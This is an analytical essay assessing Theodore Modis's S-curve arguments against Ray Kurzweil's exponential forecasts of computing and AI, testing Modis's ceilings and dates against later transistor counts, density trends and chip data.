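# Theodore Modis on Moore's law and the limits of exponential computing growth

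## What were Modis and Kurzweil disagreeing about?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles about every two years. This growth is exponential, meaning that it continues by the same percentage in every period with no built-in limit. Several writers have extrapolated it to predict when machines will match the human brain. The best known is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did so in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and a "singularity" around 2045, a period when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, thinks the extrapolation is a mistake. He thinks computing, like a rabbit population in a fenced field, follows an S-curve that looks exponential at first, rises fastest at its midpoint and then levels off at a ceiling.

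Modis, Greek by birth, earned a doctorate in physics at Columbia University and did research at two particle physics centres, Brookhaven National Laboratory and CERN. He then joined the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation as a management science consultant. Ten years later, according to the author biography from Ingram Academic, he set up his own consulting company, Growth Dynamics, which specialises in strategic forecasting. His main tool has always been the S-curve. In his book *Predictions* (1992), he applied it to product sales, tourism and even creativity. The Publishers Weekly review highlighted his suggestion that Mozart may have used up his creative potential by the age of 35. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 of these curves to data, at two or three a day for 22 years.

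Modis's dispute with Kurzweil began with a book review. In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked five members of its editorial board, including Modis, to review *The Singularity Is Near*, as he recalls in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). In his review, *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis called the book "para-science" and admitted that he had got fed up and stopped at around page 150 of 650, though he had evidently looked ahead to the passage near the end where Kurzweil discusses limits to growth.

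Modis had also collected some of the evidence himself. Kurzweil opens the book with graphs in which major events in evolution and technology follow one another at ever shorter intervals, and two of those graphs use lists of events that Modis had gathered for his own articles. Kurzweil credits him with condensing the lists into 28 "canonical milestones". Modis objected that the lists were weaker than the graphs made them look. He wrote that one had reached him without dates, another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the data came from a biology professor's class assignment on the Internet. Kurzweil had then counted an average of thirteen of the lists as one more independent source. Modis overstated his case a little by claiming that all the data in the chapter's graphs were his, since Kurzweil chose the events in the first two himself. But the milestones don't measure computing, and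 Kurzweil based his dates for AI on other evidence.

### Moore's law and its revisions

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote a magazine article on the future of his industry. He had only a few data points, ending with chips of 50 to 60 components. On a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth makes a straight line, the points fell close to a line representing a doubling every year. Moore extended the line by ten years to predict chips with 65,000 components by 1975, a thousandfold increase. According to *2015*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the law, the industry met this forecast, and Moore then lowered his predicted rate to a doubling every two years, or about 41% a year.

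A third figure, 18 months, is quoted most often, but it isn't Moore's. *Moore on Moore*, from The Chip Letter, reprints Moore's account of its origin. David House, an Intel executive, took the two-year doubling, allowed for the fact that transistors were also getting faster, and concluded that computer performance would double every 18 months. Modis gets the order wrong when he says that House first stretched the doubling time from one year to 18 months and Moore later stretched it to two years. His version makes growth look as if it was steadily slowing, but Moore lowered the rate only once, in 1975, and House's figure was for computer performance.

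Moore thought of the law as economics. The line he plotted in 1965 tracked the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest. The growth sustained itself because better chips brought in more customers, whose money paid for the next generation of factories. Such growth can stall because the physics gets too hard or because buyers stop paying for the improvement.

Modis and Kurzweil agreed that Moore's law would eventually stall. Moore himself said in 2003 that "no exponential change continues forever." Kurzweil expected Moore's law to reach the end of its S-curve before 2020, as Modis acknowledges. They disagreed about what would happen to computing afterwards, since Kurzweil held that new kinds of hardware would take over when flat silicon chips reached their limits.

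### Kurzweil's route to 2029 and 2045

For this reason Kurzweil based his forecast on price-performance, a broader measure than the transistor count. Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that the price-performance of information technology grows exponentially across successive technologies, and in 2005 he estimated that it doubled about every year. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty.

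In a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil estimated that a machine needs about 10^16 calculations per second to do the work of a human brain, though he mentioned that some estimates were a hundred times lower. Supercomputers had reached 10^14 by then. He expected them to reach 10^16 around 2010, and expected $1,000 to buy that speed by 2020.

Kurzweil knew that hardware alone doesn't think. He argued that the software would come from studying the brain and that, because the resolution of brain scanning was also doubling every year, researchers would have working models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. He concluded that the hardware and software together should allow a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, by the end of the 2020s. Machines able to do engineering would then redesign themselves, each round faster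 than the last, until unaided people could no longer follow.

The year 2045 comes from a further calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs from the book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil supposes that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new machines would add 10^26 calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he supposes, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. A year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which Kurzweil calls the singularity.

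AI Impacts finds the threshold arbitrary, which seems right, since it is unclear why a factor of a billion should transform the world when parity, a decade or so earlier, does not. The group also points out that Kurzweil never compares the speed of software progress with that of hardware, so his argument doesn't guarantee that the two will arrive together. He bases his date almost entirely on the hardware curve.

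The curve also has to be very steep. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take until the 2060s, but Kurzweil allows less than fifteen years because he believes the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as cheaper computing attracts more money for research. Modis objected to this "double exponential" more than to anything else in the mathematics. He wrote that it appears only when Kurzweil divides performance by price, and that because each of those follows its own S-curve, their ratio could just as well end up growing more slowly than a plain exponential.

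Kurzweil has kept both dates. On the radio programme Science Friday, in *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that he had used his price-performance chart for most of his predictions, and that matching a human would take about a trillion (10^12) calculations per second. That is one ten-thousandth of his 2005 figure. Annual doubling would take about thirteen years to cover the difference, yet he has not moved the 2029 date. He was speaking on the radio and may have been imprecise, but the date seems to depend less on the curve than his chart suggests.

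### Why early data cannot settle it

"Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential," Modis wrote in his review, and the rest of his case grows out of that sentence. The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, which has the formula

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

Here X(t) is the size of the growing thing at time t, M is the ceiling, t0 is the time of the midpoint and a sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula follows from the rule that the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains, or dX/dt = (a/M) · X · (M − X). For example, the number of rabbits in a large field rises slowly at first because there are few parents, and stops rising when the field is full because there is no spare grass. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, when X and M − X are both sizeable.

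Under the same rule, the percentage growth rate at any moment is a(1 − X/M). Growth therefore slows from the start, but the slowing is too small to notice at first. While X is a tiny share of the ceiling M, the rate is almost exactly a, the constant rate of an exponential.

Modis illustrates this with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 100, a steepness of 0.1 and a midpoint at t = 50. The curve resembles the exponential 100e^(0.1(t − 50)) more closely the further back in time one goes.

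| Time t | Exponential | S-curve | Growth rate of the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 8.8% |
| 40 | 36.8 | 26.9 | 7.3% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 70 | 739 | 88 | 1.2% |

At t = 20 the two values differ by about 5%. Chips released in the same year differ in transistor count by far more than that, so an observer with real data at t = 20 could not tell which curve the process was following. Fifty time units later, one forecast is more than eight times the other.

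Real data can fit an exponential and an S-curve about equally well for decades. Modis fitted both to the total amount of oil that the United States had produced since 1859, and the exponential did about as well as the S-curve on all the data up to 1951. The two curves diverged only after that. He was therefore unimpressed by the high correlation coefficients that Kurzweil printed on his exponential graphs. He pointed out that a steep straight line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly, even though either would be a terrible description of the other.

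A true exponential has no "knee", or point where growth begins to look explosive, though Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the knee of its curve. When Modis drew the same exponential on four different vertical scales, the apparent knee moved from t = 70 to t = 7. An S-curve does have a midpoint and a ceiling, so it makes sense to ask how far along it a process is.

The mathematics also counts against Modis, because early figures that fit an exponential are compatible with a low ceiling, one ten times higher, or one so remote that it makes no practical difference. Raising the ceiling in his example from 100 to 1,000 and moving the midpoint from 50 to about 73, with the steepness unchanged, leaves the matching exponential exactly the same. At t = 20 the new S-curve is at 4.95 and the old one at 4.74, a difference too small to see in real data. By t = 70 the new curve has reached 425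 and the old one 88.

Kurzweil granted that his exponentials would eventually turn into S-curves, but said this would happen so long after the singularity as to be irrelevant. Modis expected growth to level off much sooner. Neither could tell from the early shape of the curve when that would happen, so each needed some other reason for his estimate.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what is growing. Modis says an S-curve should be fitted only to a "species" that can multiply and has a limited niche to fill, and he concedes that the species can be hard to identify. It could be transistors on a silicon chip, or it could be calculations per dollar on any kind of machine, and a limit on transistors per chip need not limit calculations per dollar.

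Modis also warned that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data permit, so he usually ran several fits and kept the one with the highest ceiling. He and his colleague Alain Debecker had simulated 40,000 fits to measure the uncertainty. When the data cover about half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20%, at 95% confidence. The margin widens quickly when the data cover less of the curve. His fit to world population since the time of Christ put it at only 23% of the way to its ceiling, and he gave an uncertainty of up to 75% in either direction, at only 90% confidence.

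## How did Modis arrive at a ceiling for computing, and which dates did he give?

Early data could not tell Modis how high the ceiling was, so he looked for a shortcut. He found one in Kurzweil's "knee". A pure exponential has none, but if real processes tend to look explosive at about the same share of their ceilings, a forecaster who sees a knee can simply multiply up to the ceiling. Modis, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, an abstract from 2011, gave the argument in its shortest form:

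1. Every exponential in the real world is the early part of an S-curve.
2. The S-curve and the exponential become easy to tell apart at a penetration of about 13%, meaning that the process has reached 13% of its ceiling. The exponential is then 15% higher.
3. A process that has reached less than about 10% of its ceiling cannot matter much to society.
4. A trend at its knee is therefore between 10% and 13% of the way up, and has only a 7- to 10-fold rise left.

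Modis added that he could think of no trend that would become worrying if it grew by that much.

Kurzweil didn't dispute that growth has to stop somewhere, and few people would. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object to the stronger claim that one type of curve describes almost everything that grows. They accept the S-curve for quantities with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people who use the Internet, but argue that applying it to the long history of technology assumes what it is supposed to explain. The knee argument can survive this objection because it needs only some ceiling, but the height of that ceiling is hard to work out.

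### The two limits on the knee

The figure of 13% comes from a table in the 2012 chapter, where Modis compares an S-curve with the exponential it initially resembles. When the process has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds the S-curve by p/(1 − p). This is 11% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 13%, and 100% at the midpoint. These are percentages of the S-curve's current value, though Modis describes them as fractions of the ceiling. When p is 13%, the gap is only about 2% of the ceiling. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, since an observer would compare the exponential with the current value anyway.

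A gap of 15% is easy to miss, though. Transistor counts that double every two years grow by 15% in about five months, so a chip released five months late falls short of the exponential by roughly that much. Forecasters also fit their exponentials to data in which growth may already have begun to slow, and this hides part of the slowdown. This happened with Modis's own figures for American oil, where total production had reached about 20% of its ceiling before the two curves diverged.

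The more serious problem is that an invisible bend sets only a minimum for future growth. If nobody can see the bend, the ceiling is at least seven or eight times the present level, but it could equally well be a thousand times, because the bend would be invisible then too. Modis wrote in 2012 of "at least a 7-fold increase remaining". His maximum of ten times the present level depends entirely on his claim that a process below a tenth of its ceiling can't matter much.

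He defends that claim with an analogy. A tree seedling that has reached less than a tenth of its final height, he writes, may be eaten by rabbits or stepped on. Microprocessors don't behave like this. Computers already mattered a great deal when their chips had less than a hundredth of the transistors they would eventually have. Laws (2015), in *Moore’s Law@50*, gives nearly 5 million transistors for an Intel Pentium in 1995 and over a billion for the leading Intel and AMD processors of 2010. The Pentium therefore had less than half a per cent as many transistors as the 2010 processors, and a smaller share still of any later ceiling. Yet Modis's own list of 28 milestones since the Big Bang ends with the Internet, which he dates to 1995.

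The analogy fails because a seedling's chance of survival depends on its current height. A rabbit will eat a ten-centimetre shoot whether it would have grown into a shrub or a sequoia. Similarly, a processor with 5 million transistors can do the same work whether transistor counts eventually level off at 10 million or 10 trillion.

Modis also looked for knees in three historical cases, but they give him little support. In 2012 he put the knee of American oil production at 7% of the ceiling, in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses. He put the knee of world population at 8%, so both are below his own minimum of 10%. In his 2006 review, he had put the oil knee at 10% and the population knee at 8% if the population explosion began in the seventeenth century, or 28% if it began around 1950. The third case is Moore's law itself, where the reasoning is circular. He calculated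 the ceiling from an estimate of how many doublings were left, then counted the result as evidence of where knees occur.

### From five generations to three

Modis took his estimate of the remaining doublings from Gordon Moore. In 2006 he quoted Moore as expecting the industry to meet some finite limits, "but not before we get through five generations." Five doublings would multiply the transistor count by 32, but Modis reasoned that growth would slow gradually, so the actual rise would be smaller. By 2012 he reported that Moore expected three more generations, which reduced the factor to 8.

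| Version | Growth left in transistor counts | Moore's law, share of ceiling reached | Knees in general, share of ceiling reached | Growth left after a knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Under 32-fold | About 3% | 3–28% | Under 100-fold |
| 2011 | Not given | Not given | 10–13% | 7- to 10-fold |
| 2012 | Under 8-fold | About 12.5% | 7–13% | Up to 14-fold |

Modis used Moore's "not before" as a maximum, although it was a minimum. He also measured each transistor ceiling from the level at the time of writing, so the two ceilings are closer together than they look. If transistor counts doubled every two years between 2006 and 2012, they rose eightfold. Another eightfold rise would take them to 64 times the 2006 level, or about twice his first ceiling.

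The knee of Moore's law also moved. Both versions respond to the same 2005 book, but each places the knee at its own time of writing. A ceiling calculated this way will keep rising as long as chips keep improving.

### The S-curve for transistors

In the 2012 chapter, Modis also fitted an S-curve to the number of transistors per microprocessor, requiring it to level off by the late 2020s. He called this constraint conservative, and it did allow more time than Moore, who expected the end around 2015, or Kurzweil, who expected it before 2020. Because Modis chose the date himself, the fit is not evidence for it.

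With an initial doubling time of two years and 12.5% of the ceiling reached in 2012, his figures imply an S-curve that reaches 50% of its ceiling around 2018 and 90% around 2024.

Modis had to supply a date because the data came from too early in the curve to determine one. The 20% margin of error from his simulated fits applies only when the data cover at least half of the curve. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) gave the confidence level for that margin as 90%, though Modis later quoted it as 95%. In *Predictions*, Modis explains that slower growth goes with a higher ceiling, so a small error in the curve's steepness can accompany a large error in its ceiling.

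Modis estimated that transistor counts had covered only an eighth of their growth curve in 2012. World population since the time of Christ had covered about twice as much of its curve, by his estimate, and he allowed for a 75% error in that fit. The error in his transistor fit should therefore be even larger, but he didn't give a figure for it, although he had criticised Kurzweil for failing to estimate uncertainties.

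The population example also has problems. Modis gives the ceiling as 1.75 trillion people, but the six billion alive in 2000 were about 0.3% of that, not the 23% he reported. In 2006, he had found a ceiling of 9 billion from twentieth-century data, nearly 200 times lower. His choice of period changed the ceiling by far more than the stated margin of error.

The margins from the 1994 study also assume that a single S-curve produced the data. Internet use in the United States is a useful check. Modis thought it had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, so his data should have covered nearly the whole curve, which is the easiest case to fit. Fisher and Severini give the current figure as about 92%, which is more than a quarter above his ceiling, a large error for a quantity that cannot exceed 100%.

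Modis saw another sign of an S-curve in the lengthening doubling times of Moore's law. House's 18-month figure doesn't belong in that series because it describes performance, which can improve without more transistors. Mollick (2006) notes in *Establishing Moore's Law* that Intel's 486 processor went from 20 million instructions per second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 with the same number of transistors.

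The remaining change in doubling time, from one year to two, is much too large for the curve that Modis drew. On an S-curve, the doubling time at a penetration of p is 1/(1 − p) times its starting value. At 13% penetration it is only 15% longer than at the start, and it isn't twice as long until the midpoint. If a single S-curve explained the slowdown that Moore announced in 1975, chips would have been halfway to their ceiling by about then, and the transistor count could have doubled only once more.

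Mollick has a better explanation of the slowdown. Much of the early growth came from engineers using chip area more cleverly. Moore expected growth to slow by 1980 because he knew of a new kind of memory chip that would leave little room for further improvement of that sort. The chip failed, and growth slowed almost at once. The growth rate then held steady for nearly two decades, with memory chip density doubling about every 26 months. Growth on an S-curve close to its ceiling would have kept slowing.

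### The other forecasts

Modis gave dates or levels for several other trends in computing. In the table, FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers a computer does per second.

| Subject | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate computer power | Less than 10^25 FLOP/s | 2006 |
| Demand for computing speed | Dries up at least 25 orders of magnitude short of 10^50 FLOP/s | 2012 |
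| Windows operating systems | Growth ends by the late 2020s | 2012 |
| Microchips and PC operating systems | A lull of about 20 years, with new S-curves from about 2030 | 2012 |
| Internet use outside the US and EU | Rises from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | 2012 |
| Next major milestone, possibly AI | 2033 | 2022 |

Modis also used the knee argument to set a limit on computer power. He read from one of Kurzweil's graphs that supercomputers would reach 6 × 10^23 FLOP/s in 2045. He doubted that the trend would last that long, but accepted it for the sake of argument and treated 2045 as the knee. Less than a hundredfold growth would then remain, so he concluded that computers would never reach 10^25 FLOP/s, let alone Kurzweil's 10^50. His arithmetic is slightly off, because a factor of 30 gives about 2 × 10^25 and a factor of 100 gives 6 × 10^25, both above his limit. The error hardly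 matters, since his limit is 25 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's figure.

The date of the knee matters much more. Modis put the knee of Moore's law in the present but the knee for supercomputers in 2045, which let them reach the equivalent of tens of millions of human brains before slowing down. If he had put both in the present, when supercomputers were at about 10^14, a hundredfold rise would have ended at 10^16, Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for a single brain. Even a ceiling of 10^25 would allow one machine to match a billion brains. That ceiling would rule out Kurzweil's more distant speculations, but not superhuman AI.

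In 2012 Modis kept roughly the same limit but gave a different reason for it. He now thought people would stop wanting more speed, just as they had stopped wanting faster cars and thinner pocket calculators.

For Windows, he counted the days between successive versions. Windows XP had lasted longest. Its successor, Vista, lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 would last 53% as long if Windows 8 came out in 2012. Modis thinks that a long growth process consists of smaller S-curves, which last longest near the middle of the process. He therefore took the shorter lifetimes after XP to mean that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted. This assumes that no later version would outlast XP, which he could not have known. He also pointed out that the end of Windows would coincide with his estimate for the end of Moore's law, but he had imposed that date on the fit.

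The 20-year lull is hard to reconcile with Modis's curve for transistors. He reasoned that in a regular succession of S-curves, the slow periods last about as long as the fast ones. A 20-year lull ending around 2030 has to begin around 2010, but in 2012 the transistor curve still had seven-eighths of its growth ahead, with the fastest growth around 2018. If the lull instead comes after the curve levels off, the new S-curves would not start until the late 2040s.

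His forecast for the Internet outside the rich countries revised an earlier one. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) found that 8% of people outside the United States and Europe were online, and he expected significant growth there to take a couple of decades. By 2012 he put the figure for the rest of the world at 18%. He accepted that a ceiling of 33% could not be permanent, and expected a new S-curve after about a decade of slow growth.

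Only the forecast for 2033 concerns AI directly, and it came from his list of milestones. Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important and that each brought more change the sooner the next one followed. He fitted two curves to the amount of change per milestone. An exponential put the next milestone after the Internet in 2009. A bell-shaped curve, which traces the growth rate of an S-curve, put it in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. In 2006 he had also applied the knee argument to the same data and got a gap of about 13 years after the Internet, against 38 years from the bell-shaped curve. He described the two results as in good agreement, considering how crude the methods were.

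In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, which first came out in 2022, Modis (2024) suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. He also counted the absence of any new milestone since the Internet as evidence against the exponential. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then said that AI was the milestone and had arrived in 2023, ten years early. The 28-year gap after the Internet was closer to the 38 years predicted by his own curve than to the 14 predicted by the exponential, though he chose both the event and its date. From a new fit that includes AI, he expects the next milestone of comparable importance between 2050 and 2052.

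## Did chips level off as he forecast?

Transistor counts did not level off. Modis's 2012 estimate implies a ceiling of about 25 billion transistors per chip, and by 2020 the largest single chips had more than twice that many. But people use "Moore's law" loosely for at least four things: the number of transistors on a chip, their density, the speed of a single processor core and the cost of each transistor. All four improved quickly until the mid-2000s. Since then their rates of improvement have differed, and core speed has come closest to the levelling off that Modis expected.

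### Why single cores stopped getting much faster

Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, an essay on shrinking transistors, puts the growth of computing power at about 50% a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. Much of this growth came from increases in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Clock speed rose from about 5 million cycles a second in the IBM personal computer of 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000. It levelled off at around 3.5 billion soon afterwards and has not doubled since.

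The problem was heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had worked out how to shrink transistors without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If engineers divide every length and the voltage by k, C falls by a factor of k and V² by a factor of k², while the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power and area both fall by a factor of k², so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. With k at about 1.4, a new generation of chips had twice as many transistors in the same area, each 40% faster, for the same power.

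This rule, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. At very low voltages a transistor never switches off completely, and current leaks through it even when idle. If the voltage stays the same and k is again 1.4, running the new generation 40% faster doubles the heat per square millimetre. Chip makers therefore stopped raising the clock speed and used the extra transistors to put several cores on each chip. Extra cores only help with work that a program can divide among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, the program can never run more than ten times as fast, however many cores it has.

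Hackaday's *Exponential growth in linear time* (2015) found that yearly gains in single-core speed were modest, with no recovery since 2011. They are still modest. Apple (2026) says its M5 Ultra has up to 1.25 times the single-core speed of the M3 Ultra, which it launched 17 months earlier. That is at most 17% a year, and the underlying rate is probably lower because the cores are two design generations apart.

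Clock speed would have been a much better example for Modis than the transistor count, because it grew exponentially for two decades and then leveled off within a few years. But it doesn't fit his idea that people would stop wanting more speed, since customers would have bought a 10 GHz processor if anyone had been able to cool it.

### Transistor counts against his two ceilings

Engineers kept adding transistors after Dennard scaling ended. Modis didn't give a number for his 2012 ceiling, but he allowed for less than an eightfold rise and cited Poulson, the Intel processor he expected that year, as evidence for the S-curve. Intel said Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors, which puts the ceiling at about 25 billion. Modis's 2006 version allowed for less than a 32-fold rise. Montecito, which Intel launched that July, had just over 1.7 billion transistors, so the earlier ceiling was about 54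 billion.

The slowdown in Itanium, a line of server processors that Intel later discontinued, was a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Transistor counts in the line rose only 1.8-fold in the six years between Montecito and Poulson, when doubling every two years would have raised them eightfold, so it is understandable that Poulson impressed Modis.

Processors made from a single die, or piece of silicon, are a fairer test of the ceilings than those that combine several. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* reports that current lithography machines, which print the circuits, can't make a die larger than 858 square millimetres. Manufacturers who want a bigger processor join several dies in one package, which adds transistors without making them any smaller.

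*NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives transistor counts for four generations of NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once and have become the standard chips for AI. NVIDIA gives a count of 336 billion for their successor, Rubin, announced in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops*, 2026). The other AI chips in the table are Microsoft's two Maia processors, with counts from Lockwood's *Maia 100* and Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026), and AMD's MI455X, with a count from ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X deep dive*. The count for the M3 Ultra, a desktop processor, comes from Apple (2025).

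| Processor | Year | Dies | Transistors (billions) | Multiple of 2012 ceiling | Multiple of 2006 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Volta | 2017 | 1 | 21 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| NVIDIA Ampere | 2020 | 1 | 54 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| NVIDIA Hopper | 2022 | 1 | 80 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Maia 100 | 2023 | 1 | 105 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Maia 200 | 2026 | 1 | 140 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 2024 | 2 | 208 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
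| Apple M3 Ultra | 2025 | 2 | 184 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 12 | 320 | 12.8 | 5.9 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 336 | 13.4 | 6.2 |

Single dies passed the 2012 ceiling between 2017 and 2020, and the 2006 ceiling by 2022. The Maia 200 appears to be a single die, since Microsoft calls it "reticle-scale", meaning about as large as one exposure allows, and NAND Research estimates its area at 836 square millimetres.

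Modis could object that he plotted general-purpose microprocessors and that AI chips are different. The M3 Ultra is closer to the chips he plotted. Its two dies have 184 billion transistors in total, or about 92 billion each, which is nearly four times his ceiling. Much of each die is graphics circuitry, but most of the transistors on a die would have to be excluded to bring the count down to his ceiling.

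His timing was also wrong. His curve was due to be 90% complete around 2024, which left room for the transistor count to grow by at most another 11%. Each of Blackwell's two dies has 104 billion transistors, according to The Next Platform, and Rubin's have 168 billion each, a rise of 62% in about two years.

### Density and cost

Modis has a better case with transistor density. Dividing the NVIDIA counts by the die areas gives about 26 million transistors per square millimetre for Volta, 65 million for Ampere and 98 million for Hopper. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each Rubin die at around 800 square millimetres, which gives about 210 million per square millimetre. The doubling time for density therefore rose from a little over two years between 2017 and 2020 to about 3.4 years between 2020 and 2026.

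NVIDIA's Rubin has 16 times as many transistors as its Volta, or four doublings in less than nine years. Greater density accounts for three of those doublings. The fourth came from using two dies instead of one, and NVIDIA can repeat that only by using more silicon.

Soft Machines finds a similar slowdown by estimating the smallest area a transistor can occupy in each manufacturing process. Density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, then grew a little more slowly until 2009. From 2012, engineers stood the transistor's channel on edge like a fin, which kept density growing for about another decade. Density levels off markedly with the newest process, "2 nm".

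The names of these processes make progress look faster than it is. They once tracked a real length on the chip, but Soft Machines now describes them as a marketing device. If "5 nm" and "3 nm" were lengths, moving from one to the other would multiply density by 2.8, an increase of 180%. Density rose by about 35% from the 5 nm Maia 100 to the 3 nm Maia 200, whose dies are almost the same size. Designers don't always pack a chip as tightly as they could, so two chips can't measure a whole process, but the gap between 35% and 180% is very large.

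TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading chips, introduced its 2 nm process in 2025. It uses a new kind of transistor in which the gate, the electrode that controls the current, surrounds the channel on all sides. Apple's first 2 nm chip, the M6, came out in August 2026. It has twelve cores to the M5's ten and is up to 1.2 times as fast on work that uses all the cores, about what the two extra cores alone would give. In July 2026, AMD launched the MI455X, which is made with a mixture of 2 nm and 3 nm processes. It has 72% more transistors than its predecessor, and ServeTheHome attributes much of the increase to the 2 nm process. It is also built from many parts, including 12 compute and input/output dies by heise online's count.

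The industry expects at least one more large increase in transistor density. According to Soft Machines, the 2023 edition of the IEEE's chip roadmap projects that manufacturers will stack two transistors on top of each other in 2031, roughly doubling density. After that, it projects more layers but no further shrinking. If the roadmap is right, Modis's end date of the late 2020s will be only a few years too early for shrinking, though the number of transistors per chip could keep rising.

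Cost per transistor is the hardest of the four measures to check because manufacturers rarely publish it. It fell for decades, but since the early 2010s some industry analysts have argued that it stopped falling at about the "28 nm" process. Intel maintained that its own costs were still going down. The equipment has certainly become more expensive. Chips at 5 nm and below need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. These machines cost more than $100 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. If transistors have stopped getting cheaper, a chip with twice as many of them costs about twice as much to make, and growth depends on customers who will pay the difference, as AI companies have so far.

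### The waves in Intel's data

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, give Modis his best statistical support. They took the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild's early circuits and then from Intel's processors, and tested whether exponential growth or S-curves fit the data better.

They chose density because a higher transistor count can just mean a bigger chip. In their data, density doubled every 33 months from the early 1970s, while the transistor count doubled every 25 months. The difference comes from chip area, which doubled every 8.3 years. An extreme case they mention is the Wafer-Scale Engine from the start-up Cerebras, which has 1.2 trillion transistors. That is 48 times Modis's 2012 ceiling, but the chip is 56 times the size of the largest GPU of its time, so its density was unremarkable.

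In their exponential model, density doubled every 17 months in the first stage and every 33 months in the second. The rival model added two S-curves, with midpoints around 1979 and 2008. Each curve took 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its total rise.

Burg and Ausubel compared the models using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which measures how closely a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, because a curve with enough adjustable numbers can fit anything. Lower scores are better. The S-curves scored −40 and the exponential −26. By the usual conversion, e^(14/2), this gap of 14 means the data favour the S-curves by a factor of about 1,100.

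That factor is probably too high, because the calculation treats each year's error as independent, while the exponential's errors came in long runs. Every chip since 1999 was also denser than the exponential predicted, so the model failed partly because growth had sped up.

Burg and Ausubel also found six shorter waves in the same data, with midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. This version scored −46, better still. In a typical wave, density rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They link the waves to inventions such as the silicon gate around 1971 and printing with deep ultraviolet lasers in the 1990s. They think the pauses make economic sense because companies need time to earn back what they spent on the last advance.

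Waves like these fit Modis's picture of a long S-curve made up of smaller ones. Burg and Ausubel also fitted an S-curve to the midpoints of the six waves and concluded that density might level off after one or two more waves. They call this a "speculative leap", and six points are very few for fitting a curve. Even so, one or two more tenfold waves would raise density to 10 to 100 times its 2013 level, which is more growth than Modis allowed for the whole transistor count.

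Their data do not support a low ceiling either. The later of the two long S-curves levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre and was roughly 90% complete in 2013, when the data end. Four years later Volta had 26 million per square millimetre. Rubin's density is 21 times the ceiling, which amounts to one full wave of tenfold growth and part of another.

The comparison isn't perfect, because TSMC makes NVIDIA's chips and GPUs are not Intel processors. But it points to a weakness in the method, since an S-curve fitted to one company's chips may level off because a competitor has overtaken the company, as Modis's use of Itanium had already shown. Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and die sizes in 2014, and its manufacturing then fell behind. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* criticised the study for relying on Intel's stalled roadmap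 while TSMC and Samsung continued to advance.

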